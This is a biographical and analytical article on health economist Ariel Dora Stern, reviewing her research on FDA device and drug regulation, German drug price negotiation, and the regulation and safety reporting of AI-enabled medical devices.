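# Ariel Dora Stern: health economist at Harvard Business School and the Hasso Plattner Institute

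## Education and doctoral research at Harvard, to 2014

Ariel Dora Stern is a health economist and Alexander von Humboldt Professor at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Potsdam in Germany. She studies how regulation and payment affect which medical technologies companies develop and which ones doctors and patients use.

Stern worked in general economics and banking before she turned to health care. Her curriculum vitae (Stern, 2026) lists a bachelor's degree in economics from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 2005, with high honors and the prize for the best senior thesis in the subject. She spent the next year in Berlin as a research fellow at DIW, the German Institute for Economic Research, and then worked as a research associate at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2007 she joined the investment bank Bear Stearns as an associate economist. She was on its global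 economics team when the financial crisis broke out, according to the journalist Karen Horn's profile of her, printed with the interview *Es gibt einen klaren Mismatch in der medizinischen Regulatorik* (2024) ("There is a clear mismatch in medical regulation"). By early 2008 Bear Stearns needed emergency money from J.P. Morgan and the central bank.

Stern completed a master's degree in economics that year, which her CV lists under both the Freie Universität Berlin and Hunter College in New York. She then returned to Germany on a Robert Bosch Foundation fellowship for a year, which she spent at the state development bank KfW and a company called Direktzu. Horn dates her turn to health economics to the period after the crisis, though she had some earlier preparation for it. She had begun her undergraduate studies in biochemistry, and she names two health care economists, Amitabh Chandra and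 Jonathan Skinner, among the professors who first pushed her toward research. She had already published papers on Rust Belt cities and on falling birth rates with another of those professors, Bruce Sacerdote, and the economist James Feyrer.

Chandra later chaired her dissertation committee at Harvard, where she received her Ph.D. in Public Policy in 2014. The other members were David Cutler, a health economist; Scott Stern, who studies the economics of innovation; and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on drug regulation. Several fellowships paid for the research. The longest were a National Science Foundation fellowship in inequality and social policy (2010–2014) and a pre-doctoral fellowship in aging and health economics at the National Bureau of Economic Research (2011–2014). She also held fellowships from the Harvard Kennedy School and its Taubman Center, and a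 university grant to finish her dissertation.

### How medical devices reach the US market

Most of the dissertation, and much of what Stern has written since, concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. A medical device is a product for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease that does not work mainly by chemical action or by being metabolized. Pacemakers and contact lenses are devices, and some software is too. Congress gave the FDA its main authority over devices in 1976.

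In *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of what happens when the FDA loosens device regulation, the economist Parker Rogers (2025) explains that the agency sorts devices into generic types and assigns each type to one of three risk classes. Daily-wear and extended-wear soft contact lenses, for example, are separate types. For most Class I devices, which carry low risk, the maker only has to register its facility. For Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, the maker typically seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally sold, called the predicate. Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally require premarket approval (PMA), which rests on clinical evidence. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which Rogers cites, FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device.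 These figures are rough because the firms reported their own costs.

A new kind of device has no predicate, and the FDA's default is to put it in Class III however modest its risk. Since 1997 makers have had a way around this, the De Novo pathway. An applicant must show, as Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, summarizes the rule, that general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. General controls are the rules that apply to all devices; the FDA writes special controls for a particular type. Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, describe De Novo as less burdensome than what such innovators would otherwise have faced. They also put moderate-risk devices at 99% of all those the FDA has regulated. The PMA devices that Stern studied for her doctorate are therefore a small minority, though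 one that includes the implants on which patients' lives depend. (All these routes suit a product that stays the same once it is on sale, which software often does not.)

### The cost of going first

The first company to market a new kind of product may win patients and doctors before it has any competitors. It may also spend heavily on showing the regulator how to judge the product, and competitors then benefit from that work for free. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. For drugs, Carpenter and colleagues had already found in 2010 that the pioneer has a tiny advantage, since review takes just over a week longer, or about 1.2%, for the second drug to enter a market than for the first.

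Stern asked whether devices follow the same pattern. She had a preliminary answer by 2013 and made it the first chapter of her dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014). She published it as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by which time she was a professor at Harvard Business School. Her data came from the FDA's database of premarket approvals, and the 2014 version covered the years 1977 to 2007. The FDA gives each device a product code that marks its category. Stern counted the first device approved under a code as the pioneer and later ones as followers, and compared how long pioneers and followers had spent in the approval process.

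Pioneers spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than followers, which implies about 21 months for followers (7.2 ÷ 0.34) and 28 for pioneers. The gap is much smaller for drugs and runs the other way, with the first drug taking about a week less than the second. Stern's explanation, which FDAnews reported in *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, begins with the fact that devices differ from one another much more than drugs do. The FDA has also overseen devices for a much shorter time.

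By Stern's back-of-the-envelope estimate, a seven-month delay adds upwards of 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Her dissertation specifies that this is the opportunity cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up in a product not yet on sale. If FDA-related costs alone average $75 million, as in the survey that Rogers cites, 7% of the total is more than $5 million. In the 2014 version, the delay also equals 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies a head start of only about three to four years. When judges at an online showcase for doctoral fellows asked Stern (2013) about the rewards of being first, she readily agreed that they exist, but said that slower review reduces them for devices, while for drugs the followers wait longer.

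Stern also examines why pioneers wait. The FDA's reviewers may have to learn how an unfamiliar device acts in the body, which she calls technological uncertainty. Or nobody may have settled what an application for such a device should contain, including its trials, outcome measures and format. Either problem would delay the first applicant but not the next, so the 34% figure alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

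Stern used the FDA's classification practices to test whether unfamiliar technology explained why pioneer devices took longer to approve than followers. One example was the implantable cardioverter defibrillator, a device placed in the chest or abdomen that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. By her account, the FDA approved the first one in 1984, when its reviewers had to work out how the device interacted with the heart. More than two dozen later models followed. From 1997 on, the agency put some of them under new product codes because their design had changed; one group, for instance, used two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device under each new code was classed as a pioneer, although the FDA had known the underlying technology for over a decade. If unfamiliar technology had caused the delay, these devices should have been approved as quickly as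 followers, but they were not. Across the cardiovascular devices on which Stern ran the test, whether the technology was new did not help explain approval times once she accounted for whether the device opened a new product code. In a statement quoted in The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy*, she concluded that there was "something more administrative in the delays."

The separation is imperfect, because the FDA opened the new codes in response to design changes, and a second electrode in the heart gives a careful reviewer something new to consider. Still, a small design change produced about the delay one would expect from a real novelty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers are slow mainly because they are learning new science.

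Her evidence on guidelines supports the same conclusion. The FDA sometimes publishes objective criteria for a type of device, so that applicants know in advance how it will judge them. It then approves later devices of that type meaningfully faster. Experience may explain some of the drop, because an agency that knows enough to write criteria has presumably also become quicker at applying them. But the finding suggests that clearer guidelines would be an inexpensive remedy for delays. Innovators complained to Stern that they did not know what regulators would ask for, and that talks with the FDA often began only after clinical trials were under way. In 2013, before she had finished her dissertation, she recommended earlier talks and clearer guidelines on trials and the outcomes they should measure. She made the same argument in the 2024 interview, where she compared the innovator's position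 to shooting at a goal without knowing where it is.

Small firms are less likely than large ones to be pioneers in new device markets. Stern reads this as consistent with delay costing relatively more for a firm that is short of money. That is plausible, because a start-up with one product, unlike a large manufacturer, has no other sales to support it through an extra seven months. She is right to word this carefully, since small firms may also have less experience in running clinical trials, or may sell themselves to larger companies before the application goes in, and either would produce the same pattern.

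### What the delay does not settle

Stern's 2013 answers named two limits that matter for anyone using the 34% figure to argue about policy. The first is that her data contain only devices that won approval. They leave out pioneers that gave up partway or that the FDA rejected, as well as firms that looked at the process and never applied. The measured gap could be too small if the worst delays ended in withdrawal, or too large if the FDA tended to reject weak followers after long reviews, and the approval records don't show which.

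The study also does not weigh speed against safety. Stern told the judges that she was making no value judgment about how much risk to accept for a faster review. The extra seven months may be worthwhile, since people know least about the first device of its kind, and more questions may catch a flaw that would otherwise turn up in patients. Her results on product codes suggest that this is not the usual explanation for the delay, but they do not measure harm avoided.

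Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, modeled medical device regulation as a trade-off in which more testing yields better information but keeps products from patients for longer. In their estimates, US policy is indistinguishable from the one that brings the greatest total benefit, while the European Union could gain from more testing. Stern had argued in 2013 that European patients often benefit earlier from new technology, citing the MitraClip, a device for repairing a heart valve. European regulators approved it in March 2008, and Americans were still waiting five years later. Grennan and Town's estimates imply that some of this earlier access does not justify the reduced testing. Still, the overall amount of US testing may be about right even if the FDA delays pioneers unnecessarily by not telling them what it requires.

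Rogers studied established device types that the FDA had moved into a lower risk class over the decades, comparing them with similar types that were not moved over the same years. When the FDA moved moderate-risk types such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315% relative to the comparison groups. The number of firms entering with their first-ever device rose by 600%. Moving simpler products such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I had milder effects. Patenting rose somewhat, the number of new entrants rose by 72%, and the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. The large increases after the moves from Class III to Class II probably started from low bases, but the direction is clear enough. The biggest gains in innovation came from smaller firms with little regulatory experience, the kind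 of firm Stern found missing among the pioneers.

Safety did not clearly worsen. Serious adverse events rose after the moves from Class III to Class II, but not by a statistically significant amount, and fell after the moves to Class I. Rogers attributes part of the fall to legal liability. A manufacturer that no longer has to meet Class II requirements can no longer defend itself in court by showing that it complied with them, so it faces more risk from injured patients' lawsuits. The improvement came mostly from larger firms, which is consistent with this explanation because they cannot escape a large judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small firms can.

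Every device type in the study was already established, and Rogers finds that loosening the rules early, while engineers are still learning how a device can fail, may raise risk even as it encourages innovation. The two studies support telling pioneers sooner and more exactly what evidence they need, and reviewing mature products more lightly, but they offer little support for lowering the requirements for a device that is the first of its kind.

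### Advisers' votes and doctors' beliefs

The dissertation's second chapter also suggests that followers benefit from the pioneer's approval. Before deciding on a new product, the FDA may consult a committee of outside experts, some of whom have financial ties to industry. Stern collected the votes of more than 1,500 people at 110 such meetings over seven years. Members with a financial conflict were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The pattern came from members voting for products made by competitors of the companies that paid them, rather than by those companies. Stern's interpretation is that one approval makes the next easier, so a member with ties to a future follower has reason to want the pioneer approved. This fits her main finding, perhaps too neatly given that she called the chapter's model of voting preliminary. Her CV lists no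 peer-reviewed article based on the chapter.

Stern wrote the third chapter with Cutler, Skinner and the physician David Wennberg, and they published it in 2019 as "Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences" in a journal of the American Economic Association. The following year it was a finalist for the annual research award of the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation. The paper addresses the old question of why Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, spends far more per patient in some regions than in others. Patients in the expensive regions may want more care, or their doctors may practice differently.

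Spending records alone cannot separate the two, because a bill shows what care a patient received but not who wanted it. The four researchers therefore used surveys built on vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. They asked patients what care they would want, and asked cardiologists and primary care physicians what they would do. One vignette for cardiologists described a patient with well-controlled angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, and asked how soon the doctor would schedule the next visit. The researchers used the answers to identify doctors who favored frequent follow-up, as well as "cowboys," who leaned toward intensive treatment, and "comforters," who leaned toward palliative care. They then matched the answers to Medicare spending in each hospital referral region, the area within which patients tend to go to the same major hospitals, especially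 spending in the last two years of life.

Patients' preferences explained relatively little. How doctors' workplaces were organized, including the influence of colleagues, mattered somewhat. Doctors' beliefs about treatment were the largest single factor. In the 2014 version, beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence accounted for 36% of end-of-life spending and 17% of US health care spending.

These are statistical associations between regions, and doctors' answers about hypothetical patients are only a proxy for how they treat real ones. The second percentage is also a larger extrapolation than the first, because it extends results for Medicare patients near death to the whole health system. The ranking of causes is more reliable, and it suggests that changing what patients ask for may not cut spending much.

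## Faculty career at Harvard Business School, 2014 to 2024

Stern joined Harvard Business School as an assistant professor in July 2014. According to her CV, she was Hellman Faculty Fellow from July 2017 to June 2019 and was promoted to Poronui Associate Professor of Business Administration in July 2019. From 2018 to 2021 she also held a Junior Faculty Fellowship from the Kauffman Foundation. She had already taken up her chair in Potsdam when she spent her last three months at Harvard, from April to June 2024, as a visiting full professor.

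Stern worked in the school's Technology and Operations Management Unit, according to Harvard Medical School's biography *Ariel Stern, PhD*. For her first three years she taught the required MBA course, "Technology and Operations Management." From 2018 to 2024 she taught an elective, "Transforming Health Care Delivery." She also taught short courses for executives and doctors.

Much of the teaching at Harvard Business School uses cases, which describe a decision facing a real organization for students to debate in class. Stern's first, in 2015, was about the company Twine Health, with her colleague Robert Huckman as lead author. Huckman is also listed first on a 2019 case about the innovation hub at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, but Stern is listed first on two later cases about Somatus, a kidney care company, which suggests that she had taken over the lead. In 2018 she and Huckman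 wrote an article for *Harvard Business Review* on why so few people used apps for managing chronic disease. She wrote cases with Sarah Mehta, another frequent co-author, on the women's health company Maven Clinic and on adaptive platform trials, a flexible form of clinical trial that she also covered in a 2019 journal article.

Stern also held two affiliations outside the business school, both until 2024. From 2016 she belonged to Ariadne Labs, which ECONtribute's profile *Ariel Dora Stern, PhD* describes as a joint center for health systems innovation at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard's school of public health. She and Mehta also wrote a case about Ariadne Labs. From 2017 she was affiliated with the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science, based at Harvard Medical School, where she presented early results on the drug program described next.

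### What early advice from the FDA is worth

Stern's doctoral research had suggested that the FDA delays new devices partly by leaving their makers to guess what evidence it wants. In 2012 Congress created the Breakthrough Therapy Designation, a program in which the FDA tells the makers of certain drugs what evidence it wants. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition and fill an unmet need, and the company must have substantial preliminary evidence that the drug improves on existing therapies. Companies usually apply during or soon after Phase I trials, which mainly test safety and dosage, or Phase II trials, which test efficacy and side effects in more people. Phase III trials, the largest and most expensive, are usually still ahead.

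The FDA gives a company that gets the designation intensive advice, involving senior managers, on which outcomes to measure, which patients to enroll and what to compare the drug with. The company may also submit parts of its application before the whole is ready. The standard for approval stays the same, and the FDA got no extra money for the work.

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, tried to measure how much time this saves. Directly comparing breakthrough drugs with other drugs would be misleading, because breakthrough drugs were more likely to be cancer drugs and to take part in the FDA's other programs for speeding up important drugs. Breakthrough drugs also spent less time in trials and had higher rates of adverse events, but these differences don't necessarily mean that the designation sacrificed safety for speed.

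The researchers therefore looked for older drugs that would probably have received the designation if it had existed. They began with 396 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2018, of which 60 had the designation. For each of the 60, they searched among drugs submitted before July 2012 for the closest match in type of molecule, disease area, safety warnings, type of company and use of other expedited programs. This gave them 23 older drugs, since one could match several newer ones. They found 109 matches for 167 newer drugs without the designation in the same way. They could then calculate how much development times had changed for breakthrough-type drugs and subtract the change for the others, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes trends that affected all drugs, such as development generally taking longer over these years.

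In their model, the expected development time Y of a drug is

E[Y] = exp(α + βB + λ(B × A) + γX)

Here B is 1 for breakthrough drugs and their older matches and 0 for the rest, A is 1 for applications submitted after the program began, and X stands for other features of the drug, including its year of approval. λ measures the program's effect. The estimate implies that exp(λ) is about 0.77, so breakthrough drugs took 23% less time from the start of Phase III to the application than they otherwise would have. A simpler version of the model estimates a saving of 356 days, compared with an average of 1,458. Chandra and colleagues value this saving at more than $5 million per drug in Phase III costs alone.

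Some of their checks make it more likely that the advice was responsible. The FDA's review of finished applications did not get shorter, which fits a program that works earlier in the process. Development also did not speed up after 2012 for drugs in the older Fast Track program, which offers nearly the same benefits but not the intensive advice. Companies with less experience of bringing drugs to market saved more time in Phase III, presumably because they had more to learn about what the FDA wanted.

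The designation goes to drugs with impressive early results, but the matching criteria do not include how well the older drugs did in their early trials. A drug that works very well may need less testing with or without advice. The 2018 cutoff may also be a problem, because it excludes a drug that received the designation in 2014 and then spent five years in trials, while slow conventional drugs that started well before 2012 are in the sample. Either problem could make the program look more effective than it is.

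To study safety, the team divided the number of adverse events reported to the FDA by the number of prescriptions in a large insurance database, for periods of two to six months after approval. Total reports rose for breakthrough drugs, but reports per patient did not detectably rise. The estimates rule out only increases of more than 20% per month, and some harms take longer than six months to appear, so the abstract's claim that the program "did not impact" safety is somewhat too strong.

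The most debatable finding is how the program saved time. Phase III trials of breakthrough drugs were about 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and about 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the new drug. Trials did not get smaller. Randomization and blinding keep researchers from mistaking healthier patients or hopeful expectations for an effect of the drug. Chandra and colleagues respond that simpler trials may recruit better, since 40% of cancer trials fail to enroll as many patients as planned, and that patients may reasonably prefer a trial in which they are sure to get the new treatment. Records of other patients can also replace a control group when doctors know well how a disease progresses.

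This is a good argument when a drug shrinks tumors dramatically. But the study measures quality by safety, so it cannot show whether drugs tested in simpler trials work as well as those trials suggested. It also does not measure what the FDA gave up when its senior staff turned from other work, such as generic drugs and manufacturing problems, to breakthrough drugs.

Chandra, Stern's former dissertation chair, had already written with her on precision medicine and drugs for rare diseases. Kathleen Miller worked at the FDA, which presumably helped the team understand the agency's procedures but also meant that an FDA employee was helping to evaluate an FDA program. In 2024 Miller was first author of another paper on the designation and development times, written with Stern, Jennifer Kao of UCLA's Anderson School of Management and A. Kearsley. The Kauffman Foundation supported Stern's part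 in the original study, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledged in slides from June 2022.

The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study online in 2024, and the study won that year's science prize from the German Society of Health Economics. The print version, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), gives the same main results. The designation was a partial model for an FDA program for breakthrough devices and for the European Union's PRIME program for drugs, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

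### Predicates under recall

Most regulated devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate. A maker may choose a predicate that is under recall and does not have to mention the recall. As a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, Alexander Everhart studied how such choices relate to later recalls. He led the work, and his adviser, Pinar Karaca-Mandic, was its senior author, according to the university's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*. Stern, who had worked with FDA device records since her dissertation, was a co-author along with Soumya Sen and Yi Zhu. Everhart later moved to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow and has continued to work with Stern, including on AI devices.

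*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. The team used an algorithm to extract the names of predicates from the text of the FDA's public documents. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%, had been recalled in one of the FDA's two most serious classes.

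Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices that cited none, or roughly 21% compared with 11%. Only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, cited that many, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of predicates was associated with a recall probability 1.25 points higher. The same increase in the age of the newest predicate was associated with a recall probability 0.78 points lower, perhaps because problems with older products have had time to surface. *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls* (McCarty, 2023) reported that technological differences between a device and its predicate had no discernible association with recalls.

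The study, which its authors call exploratory, can't establish that the FDA lets flaws pass from one device to the next, though that may happen. If a certain kind of infusion pump is hard to build reliably, an old model and a new one may both develop faults, and the new one would have done so whichever predicate its maker had cited. The number of recalls also depends on how readily companies report and fix faults. Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, pointed out to Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, that even a correction to a product already in use counts as a recall. He thought only Class I recalls, the most serious kind, should cause concern.

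A second paper in the same issue of JAMA, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by a team that included Kushal Kadakia and Harlan Krumholz, examined 156 devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had predicates with Class I recalls of their own. Herper (2023) reported in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* that devices cleared on the basis of such predicates were about six times as likely to undergo a Class I recall as similar devices. The FDA replied that fewer than 150 recalls in five years was small compared with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. Henry's objection about minor corrections doesn't apply to the second study, which covered only Class I recalls, but its result could also arise because some types of device are more prone to recalls.

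On May 9, 2023, JAMA published a letter about the study by Everhart and colleagues, with a reply from Everhart, Zhu and Stern. The letter pointed out that the study depended on the algorithm that extracted the predicates. If the algorithm misreads a document, it assigns the wrong predicates to a device. Random errors of this kind would usually make the associations look weaker than they are, while errors concentrated in certain types of device could distort them in either direction.

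*Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024), a study of how algorithms could help the FDA decide on 510(k) applications, also found that recalls of predicates, especially recent ones, predict the recall of a new device. Even if predicate recalls don't cause later recalls, the FDA could use them to decide which applications deserve a closer look. Everhart proposed that manufacturers citing a recalled predicate should explain why their device does not have the same problem. This seems better supported than a ban on recalled predicates, since a manufacturer could respond to a ban by citing a different predicate for the same flawed device.

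### Paying for added benefit in Germany

In Germany, the price that health insurers pay for a new drug depends on a further assessment, beyond the decision to allow its sale that the FDA studies examine. Under a 2011 law known as AMNOG, a company may set its own price for the drug's first year on the market. During that year, assessors compare the drug with an appropriate existing treatment, a form of health technology assessment. The company and the statutory health insurers then negotiate a price based partly on the assessors' verdict, which ranges from "major added benefit" to less benefit than the comparator. Drugs for rare diseases were exempt.

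Stern, Pietrulla and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact Of Price Regulation On The Availability Of New Drugs*, followed 138 drugs that entered the German market between 2012 and 2016. Some had several uses, so there were 171 combinations of drug and disease. The assessors found an added benefit in 66 of these. Companies later withdrew 25% of the drugs without a positive assessment, compared with 2% of those with one.

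Whether this is a success depends on what patients lost. If a withdrawn drug was no better than a cheaper alternative, most patients lost little, though some may have tolerated the withdrawn drug better. A finding of no added benefit can also mean that the company's evidence was too weak to show one. The study includes only drugs that entered the German market, so it does not count any that companies kept out of Germany to avoid the process.

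The second study, *Lessons from the Impact of Price Regulation* (2020), examined the prices of 57 cancer drugs launched in Germany between 2002 and 2017, before and after the law took effect. It found that prices became more closely aligned with clinical benefit, and that negotiated prices were 24.5% lower than launch prices. Victoria Lauenroth was the first author, and Aaron Kesselheim and Ameet Sarpatwari worked with Stern on both German studies.

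Lauenroth and colleagues found no evidence that companies set higher starting prices to make up for the quarter they could expect to lose in negotiations. That is encouraging, but a moderate increase would be hard to detect with 57 drugs over 15 years, in a field where prices were changing anyway. The researchers concluded that negotiation can bring prices into line with benefit without delaying patients' access. This is plausible because companies set their own price in the first year, so they can start selling before they have agreed on one. The 2019 study also found that some drugs do not stay on the market afterward.

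In all this work, Stern treats regulation as an incentive that can speed up, delay or redirect innovation. FDA advice speeds up the development of promising drugs, whereas uncertainty about the agency's requirements slows down new kinds of devices. The 510(k) pathway favors variations on existing products, and German price negotiations reward drugs that improve on the alternatives. Her evidence is stronger on speed than on direction, because the studies start with products that reached the market and leave out those that companies decided not to develop. Two of her working papers focus more on direction. In one, she, Craig Garthwaite and Rebecca Sachs examine whether expansions of Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, led companies to develop different drugs. In the other, she, George Ball, Julia Dennett and Jeffrey Macher examine whether device recalls drive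 innovation.

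## Research and proposals on regulating medical AI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, Stern wrote more and more about how regulators should deal with software, which keeps changing after it goes on sale, unlike the drugs and most of the devices she studied at Harvard.

The 1976 device law was not written with medical AI in mind. As Stern explained in *The Regulation of Medical AI* (2022), a company cannot amend a 510(k) clearance. If it changes its device in a way the clearance does not cover, it has to apply for a new one. On a strict reading, this applies even to a change that only makes a diagnosis more accurate. The FDA did not publish formal guidance on which software changes need a new 510(k) until 2017.

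Stern's 2019 article with William Gordon, a colleague at Harvard, covered the problems that software in medical devices creates for regulators and insurers. One problem is who looks after a device once it has been sold. In a June interview, ICT&Health's *Prof. Stern* (2026), she explained that a hip implant keeps working if its manufacturer goes bankrupt, but a pacemaker may need a software update or a safety fix that no company is left to provide.

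In another 2019 article, Stern and the legal scholar Nicholson Price discussed machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. They pointed out that the FDA does not actively regulate two important groups of such systems: some software that advises doctors, and tests that a hospital develops for its own use. They also argued that companies' choice of products will depend on whether the FDA considers causal inference, meaning evidence that acting on an algorithm's output would help. For example, an algorithm might correctly predict that patients on a certain drug die more often, but only because doctors give the drug to the sickest patients. A hospital that withheld the drug because of this prediction could harm patients.

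From 2017 to September 2022, the FDA ran a pilot program that explored assessing how well a company develops software and then streamlining the review of that company's products. Stern thought a more dynamic system of this kind suited medical software. The FDA ended the pilot because of difficulties under its existing legal powers, and Stern concluded that new approaches would be hard to introduce without new legislation.

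Private insurance might serve some of the purposes of regulation in the meantime. In *AI Insurance* (2022), Stern, Goldfarb, Price and Timo Minssen observed that hospitals were slow to adopt even the most compelling AI tools, partly because of liability. Insurance would replace the risk of an unpredictable lawsuit with a known premium. Insurers would be most willing to cover products that are demonstrably safe and effective, which would give their makers an advantage, and a hospital could treat an insurer's refusal to cover a product as a warning.

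An insurer needs to know how often a product fails and what the failures cost, but new products have little history. Insurers also pay only for harm that leads to a successful claim. If an algorithm misses a tumor and nobody traces the error back to it, the insurer has no reason to raise the premium.

### Counting AI devices

In her 2022 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Stern tried to count the AI devices on the US market and identify who made them. She included any regulated device that uses AI, whether the software is the whole product or only sharpens a scanner's images.

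Stern started with 38,812 clearances from 2010 to the third quarter of 2022. Of these, 30,779 were in the eight largest medical specialties, and 30,294 of those had a machine-readable public summary. Using an algorithm from her earlier research, she identified 8,677 devices with software. She then searched their summaries for "artificial intelligence," "deep learning," "machine learning" and "neural network," which left 303 AI devices. A manual check of a random sample found no false positives.

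Radiology accounted for 283 of the 303 AI devices, or 93.4%. Companies filed 46.5% of the AI device applications from US addresses, compared with 66.3% for all devices in the sample. Israel came second with 33 AI devices and Japan third with 26. Stern emphasized that most AI devices came from privately held companies, though their share was about 61%, against 69% for all devices. She argued that small and foreign companies have the most to gain from clear rules because they know less about the FDA. This argument extends her finding about pioneers to AI, but the study has no data on approval times to test it.

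These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The FDA updated its list of AI devices on September 4, 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorizations on the list, or about 1,195 different devices after merging versions of the same product. Radiology's share was 76.2%. The FDA says the list is not exhaustive.

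Stern's search also seems to have missed many devices. The list contains 480 radiology authorizations up to the end of 2022, while she found 283. The periods differ slightly, since the list goes back to 1995 and includes the last quarter of 2022, but only 15 of the 480 date from before 2016. Many summaries probably described AI in words other than her four terms.

Stern then compared safety records over the first two years after clearance. The fairest comparison covers devices cleared through 2020, because later ones had not been on the market long enough.

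| Cleared 2010–2020 | All devices | Software devices | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 25,962 | 7,108 | 126 |
| Any adverse event report within two years | 15.9% | 14.2% | 7.1% |
| Any recall within two years | 4.4% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

She described the results as "preliminarily sanguine," but they are more clearly preliminary than encouraging, because the AI percentages are based on nine devices with adverse event reports and five with recalls. One more recall would have raised the AI recall rate to 4.8%, above the rate for all devices.

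The groups also contained very different products. Most of the AI devices were imaging software, whereas the full sample included cardiovascular, orthopedic and surgical devices. It is obvious when a catheter breaks inside a patient, but if a program overlooks a shadow on a scan, a radiologist may catch it or nobody may ever notice. Comparing AI with other radiology software would have been more informative. The FDA also warns that a report does not prove the device caused the event.

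The follow-up may also be shorter than it appears. The working paper's text describes follow-up to the third quarter of 2022, but its footnotes date the adverse event data to March 2022 and the recall data to May 2021. If the footnotes are right, a device cleared in December 2020 had about five months in which a recall could count, instead of two years. This would make AI devices in particular look safer, because so many of them were new. Healthcare Brew (2025), citing a research letter in JAMA, reported that FDA records showed 182 recall events for 60 AI devices by November 2024. That count doesn't show that AI devices are unusually dangerous, since by then there were many more of them and they had been in use for longer.

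### What adverse event reports miss

The published version of Stern's study appeared in a 2024 book with a response by Boris Babic, who then taught statistics and philosophy at the University of Toronto. Babic (2024), in *Comment on "The Regulation of Medical AI"*, praised the study but thought the numbers too small and the period too short for firm conclusions about safety. He added that one cannot tell from the data whether an event did not happen or nobody reported it.

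His more fundamental objection was that it is often unclear what counts as a malfunction. If a program reads an X-ray and gives a probability that the bone is broken, and a radiologist then makes the diagnosis, it is hard to say what a user would report unless the program crashes. Comparing reporting rates could also mislead, since models whose workings people can inspect might generate more reports simply because their mistakes are easier to spot.

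Babic also questioned the focus on harm to individual patients. A phone app that wrongly detects a high heart rate does little harm to any one user, and the FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules on such products. But if millions of users see a specialist as a result, the health system pays for the visits. Stern had described how companies handle the same gray area. Some word their claims carefully to avoid FDA review, while others seek review because insurers may be more willing to pay for a regulated product.

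Stern wrote *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) with Babic, Cohen, Yiwen Li, Melissa Ouellet and others. The paper examined 943 adverse event reports in a study of 823 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2010 and 2023.

A blood glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes dominated the reports. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices. That is hard to reconcile with its table, where the two products' categories account for 594 reports, or 63%, and the four largest categories for 82%. The reports are still concentrated enough that overall averages are a poor guide to a typical AI device. This concentration may not reflect badly on the two products, because their makers may just be more diligent about reporting.

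No report gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI than for a bandage or a hip implant, because an algorithm that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

The categories were also unreliable. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but neither attributed the death to the device. One injury report described a patient whose heart test had wrongly come back negative, but the company traced the error to a human analyst. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, which would make it look safe by that count, but both were about emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

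Babic and colleagues point out that a system built on reports of individual incidents cannot detect failures that show up only across many patients. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, the program is overestimating the risk.

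They therefore proposed that manufacturers report important changes to the training data, or to the conditions in which a device is used, every quarter. The aim is to catch three problems. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a company trains a tool on obese younger men and doctors use it on older men who are not obese. In algorithmic instability, patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get very different results. They also favored labels, like those on food, showing which patients a company had tested its device on.

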